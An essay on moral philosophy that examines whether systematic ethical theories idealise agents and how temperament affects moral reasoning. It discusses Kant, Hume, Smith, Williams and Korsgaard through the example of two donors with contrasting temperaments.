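# Moral Reasoning, Temperament and Idealised Agents in Ethics

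## The objection and the terms it uses

Moral philosophers have often tried to turn ethics into a system in which the right answer to any practical question follows from one or a few principles. The best-known example is utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if it produces at least as much well-being, counting everyone equally, as anything else the agent could have done. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, a wider family of theories in which the rightness of an act depends on how good its results are. The other standard example is Immanuel Kant's ethics, which derives duties from reason alone and applies them to every rational being.

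Critics often complain that such systems would suit a reasoning machine (a figure of speech for a reasoner with no temperament) or a perfect agent, but are useless to human beings, who think with a temperament and can bring themselves to do only so much. The complaint is still current. Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, describes three features of human psychology that consequentialism seems to neglect. People care about particular people, not just about welfare in general. They care about many different goods for their own sake. Some of those goods exist only where someone acts from the right disposition. For example, if I help you purely to improve the world, I have not given you friendship. Pettit thinks that consequentialism can make room for all this with a richer account of what is valuable, but that utilitarianism in its usual form cannot.

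The complaint can take the form of an argument:

1. A moral theory should guide human beings.
2. Human beings reason and act through a temperament, and their motivation is limited.
3. A theory made for agents with no temperament and unlimited motivation cannot guide human beings.
4. So a theory made for such agents fails as a moral theory.

To use this against utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, a critic must also claim that the theory is made for such agents, which its defenders usually deny.

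Suppose Wanda and Colin each earn £40,000 a year and have no children. Both hear and understand the same case for giving a tenth of their income to strangers in distant poverty. Wanda has been warm by temperament since childhood. Other people's distress upsets her, and helping comes easily. Colin is cold by temperament. He isn't cruel, and he sees that the strangers are badly off, but he feels almost nothing about it. (Kant discussed a similar man, who helps others without sympathy.) Each asks how much they must give. A systematic theory will normally yield about the same figure for both, since their means and the strangers' needs are the same. The critic replies that the figure is no use to Colin, or that neither of them could have reached it by reason alone.

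### Two claims in one objection

The objection conflates two replies, either of which can be true without the other. The first is the descriptive claim that moral reasoning depends on temperament. The second is the normative claim that a moral theory may not idealise the agents it governs by crediting them with powers they lack.

J. J. C. Smart held something close to the descriptive claim alone. In his half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), by Smart and Williams, he took ultimate moral principles to depend on people's attitudes and feelings. But he defended act-utilitarianism, which judges each act by whether it has the best results and which critics accuse, more than any other theory, of asking too much of human nature. Onora O'Neill is an example of the reverse. Her Kantian ethics builds principles from practical reasoning, not feeling, but Roberts, in *Primary constructivism*, describes her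 work as a reaction against theories that start from idealised conceptions of persons and ignore the limits of human knowledge.

So evidence about how people like Colin make moral judgements bears directly on the descriptive claim, but it bears on the normative claim only given a further principle about what a theory may require of people.

### Temperament, personality trait and character

Temperament is a person's fairly stable tendencies in emotion, attention and self-control, such as fearfulness or calm. *Not all babies are the same*, a 2026 study of infants, defines it as biologically based differences in reactivity (how quickly and strongly someone responds, with fear, anger or pleasure) and self-regulation (the control of those responses) that appear early in life and are influenced by heredity, maturation and experience. The same scheme extends to adults. *How Does Adult Temperament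 Relate to ADHD Symptom Domains?* (2025) divides adult temperament into surgency (positive emotion, activity, impulsiveness), negative affect (fear, anger, frustration) and effortful control (holding attention, noticing errors, coping).

Not everyone draws the boundary there. *Preschool Temperament as a Factor of Risk and Protection for Later Childhood*, a 2022 review, records one definition that restricts temperament to emotion and its regulation, and another that equates it with behavioural style, the "how" of behaviour rather than the "what". *The complex genetics and biology of human temperament*, a 2019 review, assigns self-regulation to character rather than temperament, citing Kant's view of character as what people intentionally make of themselves. The choice of definition affects premise 2. If self-control is part of temperament, then limited motivation is partly a matter of temperament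 too. Colin's habit of cancelling his standing order to a charity then looks like bad luck, whereas it looks like something to blame him for if self-control is part of character. The broader definition leaves the question of blame open, which is a reason to prefer it here.

A personality trait is a measured, fairly stable difference between adults in how they feel, think and act, such as agreeableness. Temperament is the basis for such traits but does not determine them. According to the 2019 review, children with different early profiles can end up alike, and children with the same profile can end up different. Character is the set of settled dispositions that a person has formed, partly by training and choice, and for which she can deserve praise or blame. Colin could be cold by temperament, average in agreeableness at forty, and generous in character, if he had trained himself to give.

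The word "temperament" is also ambiguous. Psychologists use it for the ways in which people differ, while Pettit, like many philosophers, uses it for the make-up that people share. Premise 2 is hard to dispute in the shared sense, since every human being reasons with some temperament or other. But this doesn't imply that Wanda and Colin have different duties or see different moral truths. To reach those conclusions, the critic needs the differences between people's temperaments to matter.

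### What a theory can idealise

Critics of moral systems often call them too abstract. O'Neill (1989), in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, argues that this is usually the wrong objection. Abstraction, she writes, "is simply a matter of detaching certain claims from others". An abstract theory omits some feature of real agents without denying that they have it, and does not depend on that feature. Idealisation, by contrast, ascribes to agents a feature they lack. Idealised reasoning depends on that feature, so it does not apply to people without it.

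O'Neill's main example is John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or aims. Rawls adds an assumption to what otherwise looks like plain abstraction when he suggests thinking of these people as heads of families, who can speak for everyone at home. This assumes that family members' interests coincide, and so obscures the question of whether families are just. O'Neill also objects more broadly that theories of this type rely on accounts of rational choice that assume more information, coherence and calculating ability than any human has. The imagined agents are enhanced versions of certain real people, which makes everyone else look defective.

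The distinction weakens the objection. A principle of giving that doesn't mention sympathy merely abstracts from the difference between Wanda and Colin. A principle idealises if it makes sense only for someone with boundless sympathy, which neither of them has, though Wanda comes closer.

An idealised agent is an imagined agent with better knowledge, reasoning, motivation or compliance than real people have. A theory can idealise one of these without idealising the others.

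Knowledge is the most familiar idealisation. Some philosophers hold that what a person has reason to do is whatever an ideal adviser, an improved version of herself, would advise her to do. In the simplest versions of this view, the adviser is improved only by having full information. Wanda's adviser, for example, would know exactly what each charity does with her money.

Computing power is different, because someone could have all the facts and still be unable to work out what follows from them. There are more ways to divide £4,000, in whole pounds, among a hundred charities than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a complete list of the results would not help Colin find the best one. In *Ethical Theories and Moral Guidance*, Väyrynen (2006) counts information and reasoning capacity as separate requirements for applying act-utilitarianism directly, and remarks that agents who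 meet both are exceedingly rare.

*Motive Utilitarianism* (Adams, 1976) describes a view on which perfect motivation is an all-controlling desire to maximise utility. Even Wanda is very different from someone with that desire, who would be drawn to a holiday or a friend only as a means to the general good.

Strict compliance is the assumption that everyone obeys the principles a theory proposes. Rawls made it for most of his theory of justice. If every comfortable person gave to the poor, Wanda's share might be 1% of her income, but many give nothing. A theory that assumes strict compliance has no ready answer to whether she still owes only 1% or must also help make up for what others don't give.

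Väyrynen suggests a limit on how far we may idealise minds. In judging whether a person can use a moral guide, we may imagine better conditions for exercising her abilities, with no bias, fatigue, impatience or anxiety, but we may not imagine greater abilities. This is sensible as far as it goes, but it is hard to apply to temperament. Väyrynen describes those distorting conditions as "usually transient", and in someone who is anxious or impatient by temperament they are not. It is unclear whether a theorist who imagines them away is imagining that person in better conditions or a different person.

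### Standards, methods and abilities

Premise 1 seems harmless because a moral theory should obviously guide people. The standard reply starts from a distinction Bales (1971) drew in *Act-utilitarianism* between two things a theory might provide, a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. A decision procedure is the method an agent should use to decide what to do.

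Bales was answering a group of objections to act-utilitarianism that closely resemble premise 3. One is that someone who stops to compare the results of saving a drowning man with the results of not saving him has, in effect, let him drown. Another is that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian must first calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Bales answered that these objections count only against one method of deciding, not against the criterion, because the right act can be the one with the best results even if people do badly when they try to work out the results. In *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*, the Polish version of the paper, Bales (1973) adds a comparison. A person in a burning building who sat down to calculate whether the jump would kill him would die in the fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless.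 With a true criterion, people would at least know what to look for and could test their rules of thumb.

If that is right, a theory can be true even if it contains a standard that only an idealised agent could apply. Whether it is also a good theory depends on how strong premise 1 is. Väyrynen considers a mild version, on which an ethical theory is better, other things being roughly equal, to the extent that it gives adequate guidance. On this version the conclusion of the numbered argument is too strong, because a theory that cannot guide people is worse in one respect but might still be the best one available. A theory can also guide people indirectly. "Give a tenth" is crude, but Wanda and Colin can both use it, and a utilitarian can recommend it if following it brings people close enough to the acts with the best results.

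Väyrynen makes another point that counts against premise 3. If a theory supplies a usable guide and a conscientious person fails to follow it because her temperament interferes, the shortcoming is in her, not in the guide. Colin can work out what to give as well as anyone, so on this view the theory has provided the guidance it should. A critic will reply that advice that fails to motivate people has not guided them. Facts about Colin will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what guidance is.

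The critic may then turn to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that a person is required to do something only if she is able to do it. Väyrynen's more exact version uses the same time for the duty and the ability, so nobody has a moral duty to do something at noon unless she can do it at noon. "Can" here means ability plus opportunity, and there are several kinds of ability. In an example Väyrynen borrows, a bomb will kill millions unless someone opens a safe and presses a button inside. A bystander is physically able to dial the right combination, but he does not know what it is. Colin has the money and knows where to send it. If he still cannot give, his problem is motivational incapacity, which means being unable to bring oneself to do an act that nothing else prevents. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of incapacity cancels an "ought".

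### Three appeals to psychology

Psychological realism is the demand that a moral theory fit facts about human psychology. In *Utilitarianism and Psychological Realism*, Rietti (2009) finds three quite different arguments for this demand.

The most modest version combines "ought implies can" with empirical psychology, and is meant to be neutral about what morality ultimately is. Rietti's example is Owen Flanagan, who requires moral ideals to be possible for creatures like us. In Colin's case, we would mainly need to find out whether people of his temperament can give £4,000 a year.

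Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argue that living by the theory would harm people psychologically and hinder their flourishing, even if they were able to live by it. Rietti reads Stocker as holding that the reasons a theory offers should be suitable as motives. If Wanda visits a sick friend out of affection, but her theory justifies the visit only by its contribution to total welfare, her motive differs from her justification, and Stocker counts that as a fault in the theory.

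The third appeal, which Rietti calls "thick" and illustrates with Elizabeth Anscombe, makes human nature the basis of a theory of value, not just a limit on a theory with some other basis. One would start with an account of what it is for a human being to live well, then ask whether Colin's coldness is a defect by that standard.

Rietti concludes that the main challenge to utilitarianism is metaethical rather than empirical: it concerns the nature and basis of moral claims, not human psychology. Utilitarians can accept the facts about human beings, but they and their critics disagree about how much normative weight those facts should have, and why. The essay *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, for example, describes how ordinary moral thinking departs from utilitarianism over impartiality, maximising, the role of consequences and what is valuable, and asks whether the problem in these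 cases lies with utilitarianism or with our intuitions. A survey finding that most people are more like Colin than Wanda would not answer that question.

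## The view that morality binds every rational agent, whatever its temperament

One answer to the critic is that Colin's coldness has no bearing on whether he must help, because moral requirements do not depend on temperament in the first place. Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, published in 1785, gave the best-known argument for this. He starts from what he takes to be everyone's idea of duty. The rule against lying does not hold only for people who dislike lying, and he thinks it does not hold only for human beings either. The argument runs roughly like this:

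1. A moral requirement holds unconditionally: it binds a person whatever she happens to want or feel.
2. A requirement that rested on a temperament, or on human nature in general, would bind only those who have that temperament or that nature.
3. So moral requirements do not rest on temperament or on human nature.
4. Reason is what all the beings who can have duties share.
5. So moral requirements rest on reason, and they bind every rational being.

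In Kant's terms, a hypothetical imperative is a requirement that depends on some further aim. "Give, if you want to stop feeling upset about the poor" is decent advice for Wanda, but Colin isn't upset, so it gives him no reason to donate. A categorical imperative has no such condition, and Kant holds that only categorical imperatives are moral laws.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that moral requirements are unconditional. Kant presents this claim as an analysis of a concept we already have, and he admits that the analysis leaves open whether "duty" is an empty concept, a question he postpones to the last part of the book. So a critic can accept the analysis and conclude that there are no moral requirements. The step about human nature is also more debatable than the step about temperament. If morality rested on something that all human beings share, it would still bind Wanda and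 Colin equally. Kant rules this out because he thinks a moral law must be necessary, whereas human nature is contingent. Someone who only wants to stop people from using their temperament as an excuse need not agree with him about human nature.

Kant holds that reason supplies a test of whether you may act on a principle, which is whether you could also will it to be a universal law. One of his examples is a man who could be Colin. He is doing well, sees others in hardship and thinks it is no concern of his. He wishes them no harm, but he doesn't want to help. Kant grants that the human race could survive if everyone thought like this. But he argues that the man cannot will such a world, because he may one day need help himself and would have left himself no hope of getting it. The argument relies on the man's possible need rather than on sympathy, so Kant keeps temperament out of the ground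 of the duty while still recognising that people depend on each other.

The test also does not set one amount that Wanda and Colin must both give. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant holds that everyone must make the happiness of others an end, at some sacrifice to themselves, but that nobody can fix how far this duty extends. A principle of giving up one's own true needs for others would defeat itself if everyone followed it. Those needs depend partly on a person's own feelings, and Kant leaves each person to judge what theirs are. So temperament can affect how much someone gives, but not whether they have the duty.

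### The holy will and the human will

Kant describes a holy will, such as God's, which chooses only what reason recognises as good. A holy will falls under the same moral laws as a human will, but there would be no point in telling it what it ought to do, since it would do it anyway. Human beings have inclinations that often conflict with these laws, so for them the laws take the form of commands about what they ought to do.

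The holy will is an idealised agent, but Kant does not attribute such a will to human beings, and his imperatives presuppose agents who feel temptation. In O'Neill's terms, he abstracts from temperament. He does seem to idealise what people are able to do. In the *Groundwork* he claims that pure honesty in friendship is a duty even if there has never yet been an honest friend. Later, he insists that we must estimate people's moral power by what the law requires, not by what we observe of them. He softens this by distinguishing power from strength. We must assume that everyone has the power to overcome contrary impulses, but people have to acquire the strength by reflecting on the law and by practice. When Colin cancels his standing order, then, Kant would say that he was weak, not that he was unable to keep it up. Kant infers Colin's power from his duty, not from any observation of him, and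 anyone who thinks that some people cannot bring themselves to act will object to that inference.

Some writers on machine ethics, the study of how machines should make moral choices, make the opposite complaint, that existing moral theories assume a human reasoner. This objection applies only partly to Kant's theory. He intends his moral law to bind any rational being, but his commands would be out of place for an artificial agent that had no inclinations to overcome.

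### Two men who help without sympathy

Kant's best-known remarks on temperament come in a discussion of what gives an action moral worth. A shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because it is good for business does the right thing, but not from duty. Kant says this case is easy because the shopkeeper's motive is plainly self-interest. It is much harder to tell what moves someone who directly enjoys doing what duty requires, so Kant imagines such a person losing that enjoyment.

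Some people, like Wanda, have so much sympathy that they delight in making others happy. Kant thinks their help deserves praise and encouragement but has no true moral worth. He compares their sympathy to the love of honour, which does good when it happens to aim at something good. He then supposes that one of these people falls into a grief so deep that the troubles of others no longer move him. The man still has the means to help, so he drags himself out of his numbness and helps from duty alone. Kant says that his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. Because only the man's feelings have changed, the example isolates the motive of duty and illustrates how it could work unaided.

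Kant describes a man who is cold by temperament and has never had much sympathy. He is honest, and perhaps he is indifferent to the sufferings of others because he bears his own with great patience and expects everyone else to do the same. Kant thinks that by helping others from duty, this man can give himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could have. People are born with unequal amounts of sympathy, so if moral worth consisted in sympathy, this man would have had little chance of it from birth. Kant instead locates moral worth in character, which he thinks is open to anyone.

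Neither example is evidence that anyone has ever acted this way. Kant himself says that experience cannot establish with certainty a single case of action from pure duty, because a hidden impulse of self-love may always have been at work. He stipulates that the grieving man acts without any inclination. Hume denied that reason alone can move anyone, so a follower of his would reply that this is impossible. The cold man also poses a problem for Kant's argument about universal law, because someone who asks for no help, and thinks others should ask for none, might sincerely be willing to live in a world without it. Kant would have to answer that the man is wrong about what he may one day need.

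The poet Friedrich Schiller mocked the idea that helping without pleasure is worth more. In the English version quoted in Simmons's *Kant on Moral Worth* (1989), a speaker complains, "Gladly I serve my friends, but alas I do it with pleasure", and worries that he is therefore not virtuous. He is advised to try to despise his friends, and then to do his duty with aversion. Simmons takes the joke to express a common worry about Kant, that if an action has moral worth only when someone does it from duty, helping a friend out of affection seems to have none. Gauthier, in *Schiller's Critique of Kant's Moral Psychology* (2020), stresses that Schiller was joking and that the joke rests on a serious but understandable misreading of Kant.

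Herman (1981), in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*, explains the misreading. She was responding to Richard Henson, who had suggested that Kant might have had two notions of moral worth, only one of which excludes cooperating inclinations. On Herman's view, duty must be the motive that determines the action, but the agent may have other interests in the action too. Wanda may enjoy giving, and even look forward to it, provided she gives because it is right. Sympathy on its own produces right actions only by luck. If a swindler weeps in front of Wanda, sympathy will move her to help him too, whereas a concern to do what is right gives her a reason to check his story.

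This fits the text fairly well. Kant needs examples without inclination because they make the motive easy to see, which does not imply that inclination spoils an action. In his later work, he also identifies a related mistake, which is that people tend to rank human virtue above holiness because a holy being never has anything to resist. Kant calls this an illusion. We can measure moral strength only by the obstacles it could overcome, and we then confuse the measure with the thing measured. By the same reasoning, Colin's struggle may be better evidence of a good will than Wanda's ease, without making him the better person. But Schiller's serious view, which he set out in the essay *On Grace and Dignity* (1793), was that virtue is complete only when a person's inclinations agree with her duty. Herman's reply allows Wanda her pleasure but does not make it part of her virtue.

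### Kant's use of psychology

In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that moral philosophy borrows nothing from knowledge of human beings, even when we apply it to them. He allows that people need judgement sharpened by experience to see where moral laws apply and to make them effective. His later work gives psychology much more room. In the *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), he describes a separate science called moral anthropology, which studies the conditions in human nature that hinder or help people in carrying out moral laws, and the ways of strengthening moral principles, such as education. He says that ethics cannot be founded on this science but can be applied to what the science describes.

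The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality* describes the same division of labour, in which Kant draws heavily on observations of human nature in his normative ethics but insists that we must discover the supreme principle of morality without them. Borges (2017), in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, argues that Kant's later book itself moves from pure ethics to practical anthropology. On her account, Kant first conceived it as an a priori theory, one that owes nothing to experience, but ended up writing about how the moral law applies to beings with senses and feelings.

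Kant's reason for putting the pure part first is partly empirical. He argues that if we start from what people manage to do, we risk calling a standard unattainable when people miss it only because nobody has presented it to them in its purity. In a note in the *Groundwork*, he similarly says that teachers of virtue achieve so little because they pile up every incentive they can find, which weakens the teaching they are trying to strengthen. Kant thinks that even fairly young children feel the force of an example in which someone does right with nothing to gain. He may be right, but observing how children learn could refute this claim.

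For Kant, temperament belongs to the empirical part of ethics. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he keeps the ancient division into four temperaments, treating the sanguine and the melancholic as temperaments of feeling, and the choleric and the phlegmatic as temperaments of activity. He holds that temperament, unlike character, comes from nature. Colin could learn from this classification which obstacles he is likely to meet, but not what he ought to do.

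Kant nevertheless thinks that people have duties concerning their feelings. *Active Sympathetic Participation* (Fahmy, 2009) examines his account of sympathy in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant denies that anyone has a duty to feel sad or happy along with others, and he compares the spread of such feelings to that of a contagious disease. But he thinks we have a duty to take an active part in the fate of others, and so an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassionate feelings. He says we should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare ourselves pain. Most commentators, according to Fahmy, read this as advice on how to be more useful. She argues that engaging with people in a way that responds to their situation is a duty in its own right, and one that nobody can fulfil anonymously, as they could a duty to give money. If she is right, Colin's standing order would not fulfil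 it.

Fahmy's account of cultivation goes beyond what Kant wrote, as she acknowledges. It involves exposing yourself to other people's joys and sorrows, removing obstacles such as envy and indifference, and trying to keep only the sympathies you can endorse on reflection. The same duty therefore requires different things of Wanda and Colin. Colin has to put himself where suffering might affect him, while Wanda has to learn not to let a self-pitying friend or a cunning lawyer play on her feelings. Kant also predicts that people who often do good, and see it succeed, come to love those they have helped, which should encourage Colin. Together, these points answer the critic better than the *Groundwork* does, because they let temperament affect what a person must do but not whether she has duties.

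Kant also thinks that a person could not have duties without four feelings or dispositions: moral feeling (pleasure or displeasure at the thought that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty), conscience, love of one's neighbour, and respect for oneself. Nobody can have a duty to acquire them, because one must already have them to be under any obligation. Kant does not count them as part of temperament, since he thinks that consciousness of the moral law produces our awareness of them, but they still complicate the claim that reason is enough. Colin feels almost nothing for distant strangers, but he has moral feeling as long as it bothers him to neglect a duty. Kant calls a human being whom nothing of the kind could ever bother "morally dead", and it is hard to see how such a person could have duties on this account. Kant asserts that there are no such people, but whether some people with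 psychopathy come close is an empirical question.

### Smith's derivation from ideal agency

Michael Smith tries to reach a Kantian conclusion from a thinner idea of reason. In his 2018 lecture *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, he contrasts morality with club rules, national laws and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which all reflect the interests of some group. Even the Declaration covers only what human beings do to each other. Morality, he argues, applies to any rational agent that can understand how its conduct affects others. That would include extraterrestrials, if there are any, but not a shark that attacks a swimmer.

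An agent, in Smith's sense, is a being that can form beliefs in the light of evidence and act to realise its desires. This definition is one that a follower of Hume could accept, as it places no limit on what the agent may want. Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, explains that for Smith the concept of an agent works like the concept of a toaster or a burglar: to grasp it is to know what makes a good one. A good agent knows the world and realises its desires. An ideal agent does both as reliably as possible, whatever the world is like and whatever it desires. The derivation then goes as follows:

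1. Knowing the world and satisfying one's desires can conflict. An agent that wants to believe that grass is red cannot satisfy this desire and also know that grass is green.
2. An ideal agent must be free of such conflicts, so it must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own capacity for knowledge.
3. What an agent does today can damage its capacities tomorrow. So it must also want not to interfere with its later self, and to help develop and maintain that self's capacities.
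4. Other agents can damage its capacities too. These are secure only among agents who want to help and not to interfere, and it would be arbitrary for an agent to have this concern for itself and not for everyone.
5. Real agents have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want them to do. So every agent has reason to help others acquire and keep these capacities, and not to interfere with their use.

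Smith thinks these principles support much of liberal morality, including education, health care and equal opportunity for all. But they can conflict. For example, stopping someone from taking a drug that will damage his mind helps him but also interferes with him. Davis argues for a presumption against interfering in such cases.

For Smith, as for Kant, temperament mainly affects how people manage to comply with morality. Smith imagines resisting unhealthy food by picturing his mother's disappointed face. This would work for many people but not for everyone, and perhaps not for an extraterrestrial that never had a mother, so each agent has to find out what works for it. People with poor impulse control are under the same prohibition on harming others, though Smith allows that they may have an excuse when they break it.

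The move from self to others is the most doubtful step in the derivation, and Davis notes that it has long been controversial in such theories. If my capacities are safer when others want to help me, I have an interest in their being helpful. It does not follow that I must want to help them, especially if they are far away and can do nothing to me. Smith replies that other agents are related to me much as my later self is. He also argues that I would have reason to protect the capacities of a successor who had changed so much that he was no longer me. That is plausible for a successor who carries on my projects, but less so for a stranger.

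Even if every step of the argument is sound, Colin could decline to be the kind of agent Smith describes. David Enoch (2006) raised this objection to attempts to derive requirements from the nature of agency. He imagined a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the aims these theories treat as essential to agency, and asked why it should care that it is not an agent. Similarly, a good burglar is quiet, but this gives nobody a reason to be a good burglar. Defenders usually reply that agency, unlike burglary, is not optional, because anyone who asks for reasons and acts on them is already forming beliefs and pursuing desires.

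The reply proves less than Smith needs. Colin cannot stop being an agent while he makes up his mind about the £4,000, but he can be a competent one without caring whether his powers would survive every possible change in his desires and surroundings. A competent agent knows what he needs to know and mostly gets what he wants. Smith's case for helping strangers depends on a far more demanding standard, that an agent's powers would survive all such changes. No human being meets that standard, and Smith has not shown why Colin should mind falling short of it.

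## The view that moral reasoning cannot work without temperament

Kant and Smith both hold that Colin has a reason to help strangers, whatever he feels about them. Their opponents think this overestimates what reason can do, and they make three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that reason alone does not motivate anyone, so Colin will not give unless he already has some feeling or desire that giving would serve. The second is that without such a motive he has no reason to give. The third is that temperament affects which moral theories people find convincing, as well as how they act.

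### Hume on what moves people

David Hume gave the best-known argument for the most modest claim in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), more than forty years before Kant's *Groundwork*. His target was the idea that reason and passion fight for control of a person and that virtue consists in reason winning. "Passion" is his word for any desire or emotion. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argues like this:

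1. People reason in two ways. They work out abstract relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or they learn about causes and effects from experience.
2. Abstract reasoning affects what people do only by helping them with causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.
3. Knowledge of causes and effects moves people only if they already care about the cause or the effect. If Colin did not care at all whether a stranger lived, learning that a donation would save her would not move him to donate.
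4. So reason alone never produces an act of will.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion. Reason has no impulses of its own, so it cannot oppose a passion either.

Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". His second argument for this is that passions, unlike beliefs, do not represent the world and so cannot be false. Being angry is like being thirsty or more than five feet tall in this respect. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief about what exists or which means will work, but the mistake is in the belief. Hume therefore says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. By this standard, Colin can keep his £4,000 without making an error of reasoning.

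People do seem to act from reason against their feelings, as Kant's grieving man does when he helps others despite his numbness. Hume explains such cases by calm passions, such as benevolence, kindness to children and a general desire for what is good. These cause so little felt emotion that people mistake them for reason. On this account, the grieving man acts on a quiet desire, perhaps to be decent. When a calm passion conflicts with a violent one, which one a person acts on depends on their general character or present disposition. Hume calls the tendency to act on the calm passions strength of mind, and thinks nobody has it all the time. On his view, then, temperament supplies motives and helps determine which ones people act on.

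The appeal to calm passions is hard to refute, which is partly a weakness. If every cool and deliberate action counts as a sign of a calm passion, no action could count against the theory. The argument must then rest on steps 1 and 3, which depend on Hume's view that reasoning only discovers truths about ideas or facts. Kant thinks that reason also tests principles of action, a role that Hume's list of two kinds of reasoning excludes from the start.

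Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume extends the argument to morality. In his view, moral views influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so moral views are not conclusions of reason. His opponents thought that right and wrong consist in relations that are the same for every rational being. To show that such relations bind everyone, he says, they would also have to prove that recognising them must move every well-disposed mind. Hume thinks nobody could prove this in advance, because only experience can teach us what moves a mind. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

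Hume also gives the example of an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills the oak. He argues that the relations between the two trees are the same as those between a parent and the child who murders him, yet nobody blames the sapling. If someone objects that the child chose to kill, Hume answers that the choice is only a different cause of the same relations. This answer seems too quick, because his opponents could say that one person's intention to kill another is exactly the kind of relation that matters.

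The extension to morality also needs the premise that moral views move people by themselves. Hume's evidence is that people often do things because they think them obligatory. But we would see the same thing if moral views were ordinary beliefs and most people wanted to do what is right. In that case, Colin could work out by reason that he ought to give, and only his wanting to do it would depend on his temperament.

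Even if every step is sound, the argument gives the critic of moral systems fairly weak support, because the temperament it makes morality depend on is mainly the make-up that people share. Hume counts benevolence among human instincts, so he can say that nearly everyone has some motive to help.

### How far philosophy can change a person

Hume's essay "The Sceptic" (1742) discusses the differences between people in more detail. Its speaker, the Sceptic, holds that "mankind is almost entirely guided by constitution and temper", and that general maxims affect people only so far as they touch their tastes or feelings. He thinks a man with moderate passions and a lively sense of honour will behave well and recover quickly when he lapses. A man born with no sympathy and no desire for esteem is incurable, because he does not even want a better character. If told about the pleasures of friendship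 and generosity, he can reply that only people made to enjoy them find them pleasant. Hume also writes that we do not choose the constitution of our minds any more than that of our bodies.

The Sceptic complains that philosophical advice is too subtle to stay with people in daily life, and that when it does take hold, it weakens good passions along with bad ones. For example, philosophers used to advise people not to be angry at wrongdoers, since nobody is angry at an ape for its malice. Someone who took this to heart would think worse of human beings and so care less about them. The Sceptic has more faith in habit. If Colin made himself give for long enough, he might come to dislike meanness. But he would need conviction and resolve to begin, and the Sceptic thinks that only people who are already tolerably virtuous have these. This is a difficulty for Kant's hopeful prediction that people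 who often do good come to love those they help, since the prediction applies only to people who have started. Colin, who is not cruel and can see that the strangers are badly off, may well have enough virtue to start.

Hume may not have believed all this. "The Sceptic" is one of four essays, each in the voice of a philosophical type, and Hume warned readers that in them "a certain Character is personated". Stuart-Buttle, in *‘The sentiments of sects’*, takes the warning seriously and criticises commentators who identify Hume with the Sceptic. Sider Jost (2009), in *Hume's Four Philosophers*, argues that Hume used the four essays to recast crucial arguments from the *Treatise*. Both could be right, since Hume says in his own voice in the *Treatise* that temper decides between competing motives, but the Sceptic's pessimism about changing one's temper is less clearly his own view. In a footnote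 he later added in his own voice, Hume says that the Sceptic perhaps goes too far, since some reflections do calm the passions.

Hume had personal grounds for doubt. As a young man, he tried to improve his temper by reading Cicero, Seneca and Plutarch and repeatedly reflecting on death, poverty and pain. According to Stuart-Buttle, this brought on a long depression.

### Whether reasons depend on motives

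Hume's argument is about what moves Colin, and it does not settle whether he has a reason to give that he fails to act on. Bernard Williams held that he has no such reason. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains, Williams argued that a person must be able to act for any reason he has, so a reason must be capable of explaining what he does. If a consideration connects with nothing that Colin cares about, even when he knows all the facts, it could never explain his action and so is not a reason for him. Williams calls reasons that depend on a person's motives internal reasons, and he holds that there are no others.

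On Williams's view, people do not always have reason to do what they currently want. In his example, a man who wants to drink gin believes that his glass contains gin, but it contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in the glass but has no reason to. In fact he has a reason not to, because he would lose the desire if he knew the truth. Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive he has, or one he could acquire by what Williams calls a sound deliberative route, which is reasoning that starts from his present beliefs and concerns and builds on them.

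On this view, differences in temperament matter a great deal. Wanda has a motive to give because she already cares about the people her money would help. Colin has a reason to give only if he could reason his way to giving from his own concerns. The Encyclopedia discusses a similar problem about a bank robber. If stopping would achieve nothing he cares about, he has no reason to stop. However, he probably wants to be part of society and to have other people's love and admiration, and he could reason from those desires to giving up robbery. This is plausible for robbery but less so for Colin's £4,000, since few people would shun a man for failing to give a tenth of his income to distant strangers.

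Someone who accepts Williams's view can still say that morality demands something of Colin. The Encyclopedia suggests separating moral demands from moral reasons. The demand would then rest on the reasons other people have for wanting him to give, and on the hope that he might come to share them. It would still apply to everyone, but a person could ignore it without being irrational, a possibility Kant wanted to rule out.

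Christine Korsgaard replied to Williams in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She agrees that a reason must be able to motivate a person, but only so far as that person is rational. People often fail to be rational, even about their own goals. Someone who wants to keep his teeth may know that he needs a dentist and still not go, because he is frightened or depressed. Nobody concludes that he has no reason to go. Similarly, Colin's indifference to an argument for giving might show that the argument gives him no reason, or that he is not responding rationally.

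To decide between these, we would need to know what reason requires. If reason requires only that people take the means to their ends, Williams is right that Colin may have no reason to give. But if reason also requires people to test their principles as Kant proposed, the test is part of sound deliberation, and anyone who can reason could reach the motive, whatever his other desires. Korsgaard concludes that doubts about whether reason can motivate people have no independent force, because they rest on doubts about what reason requires.

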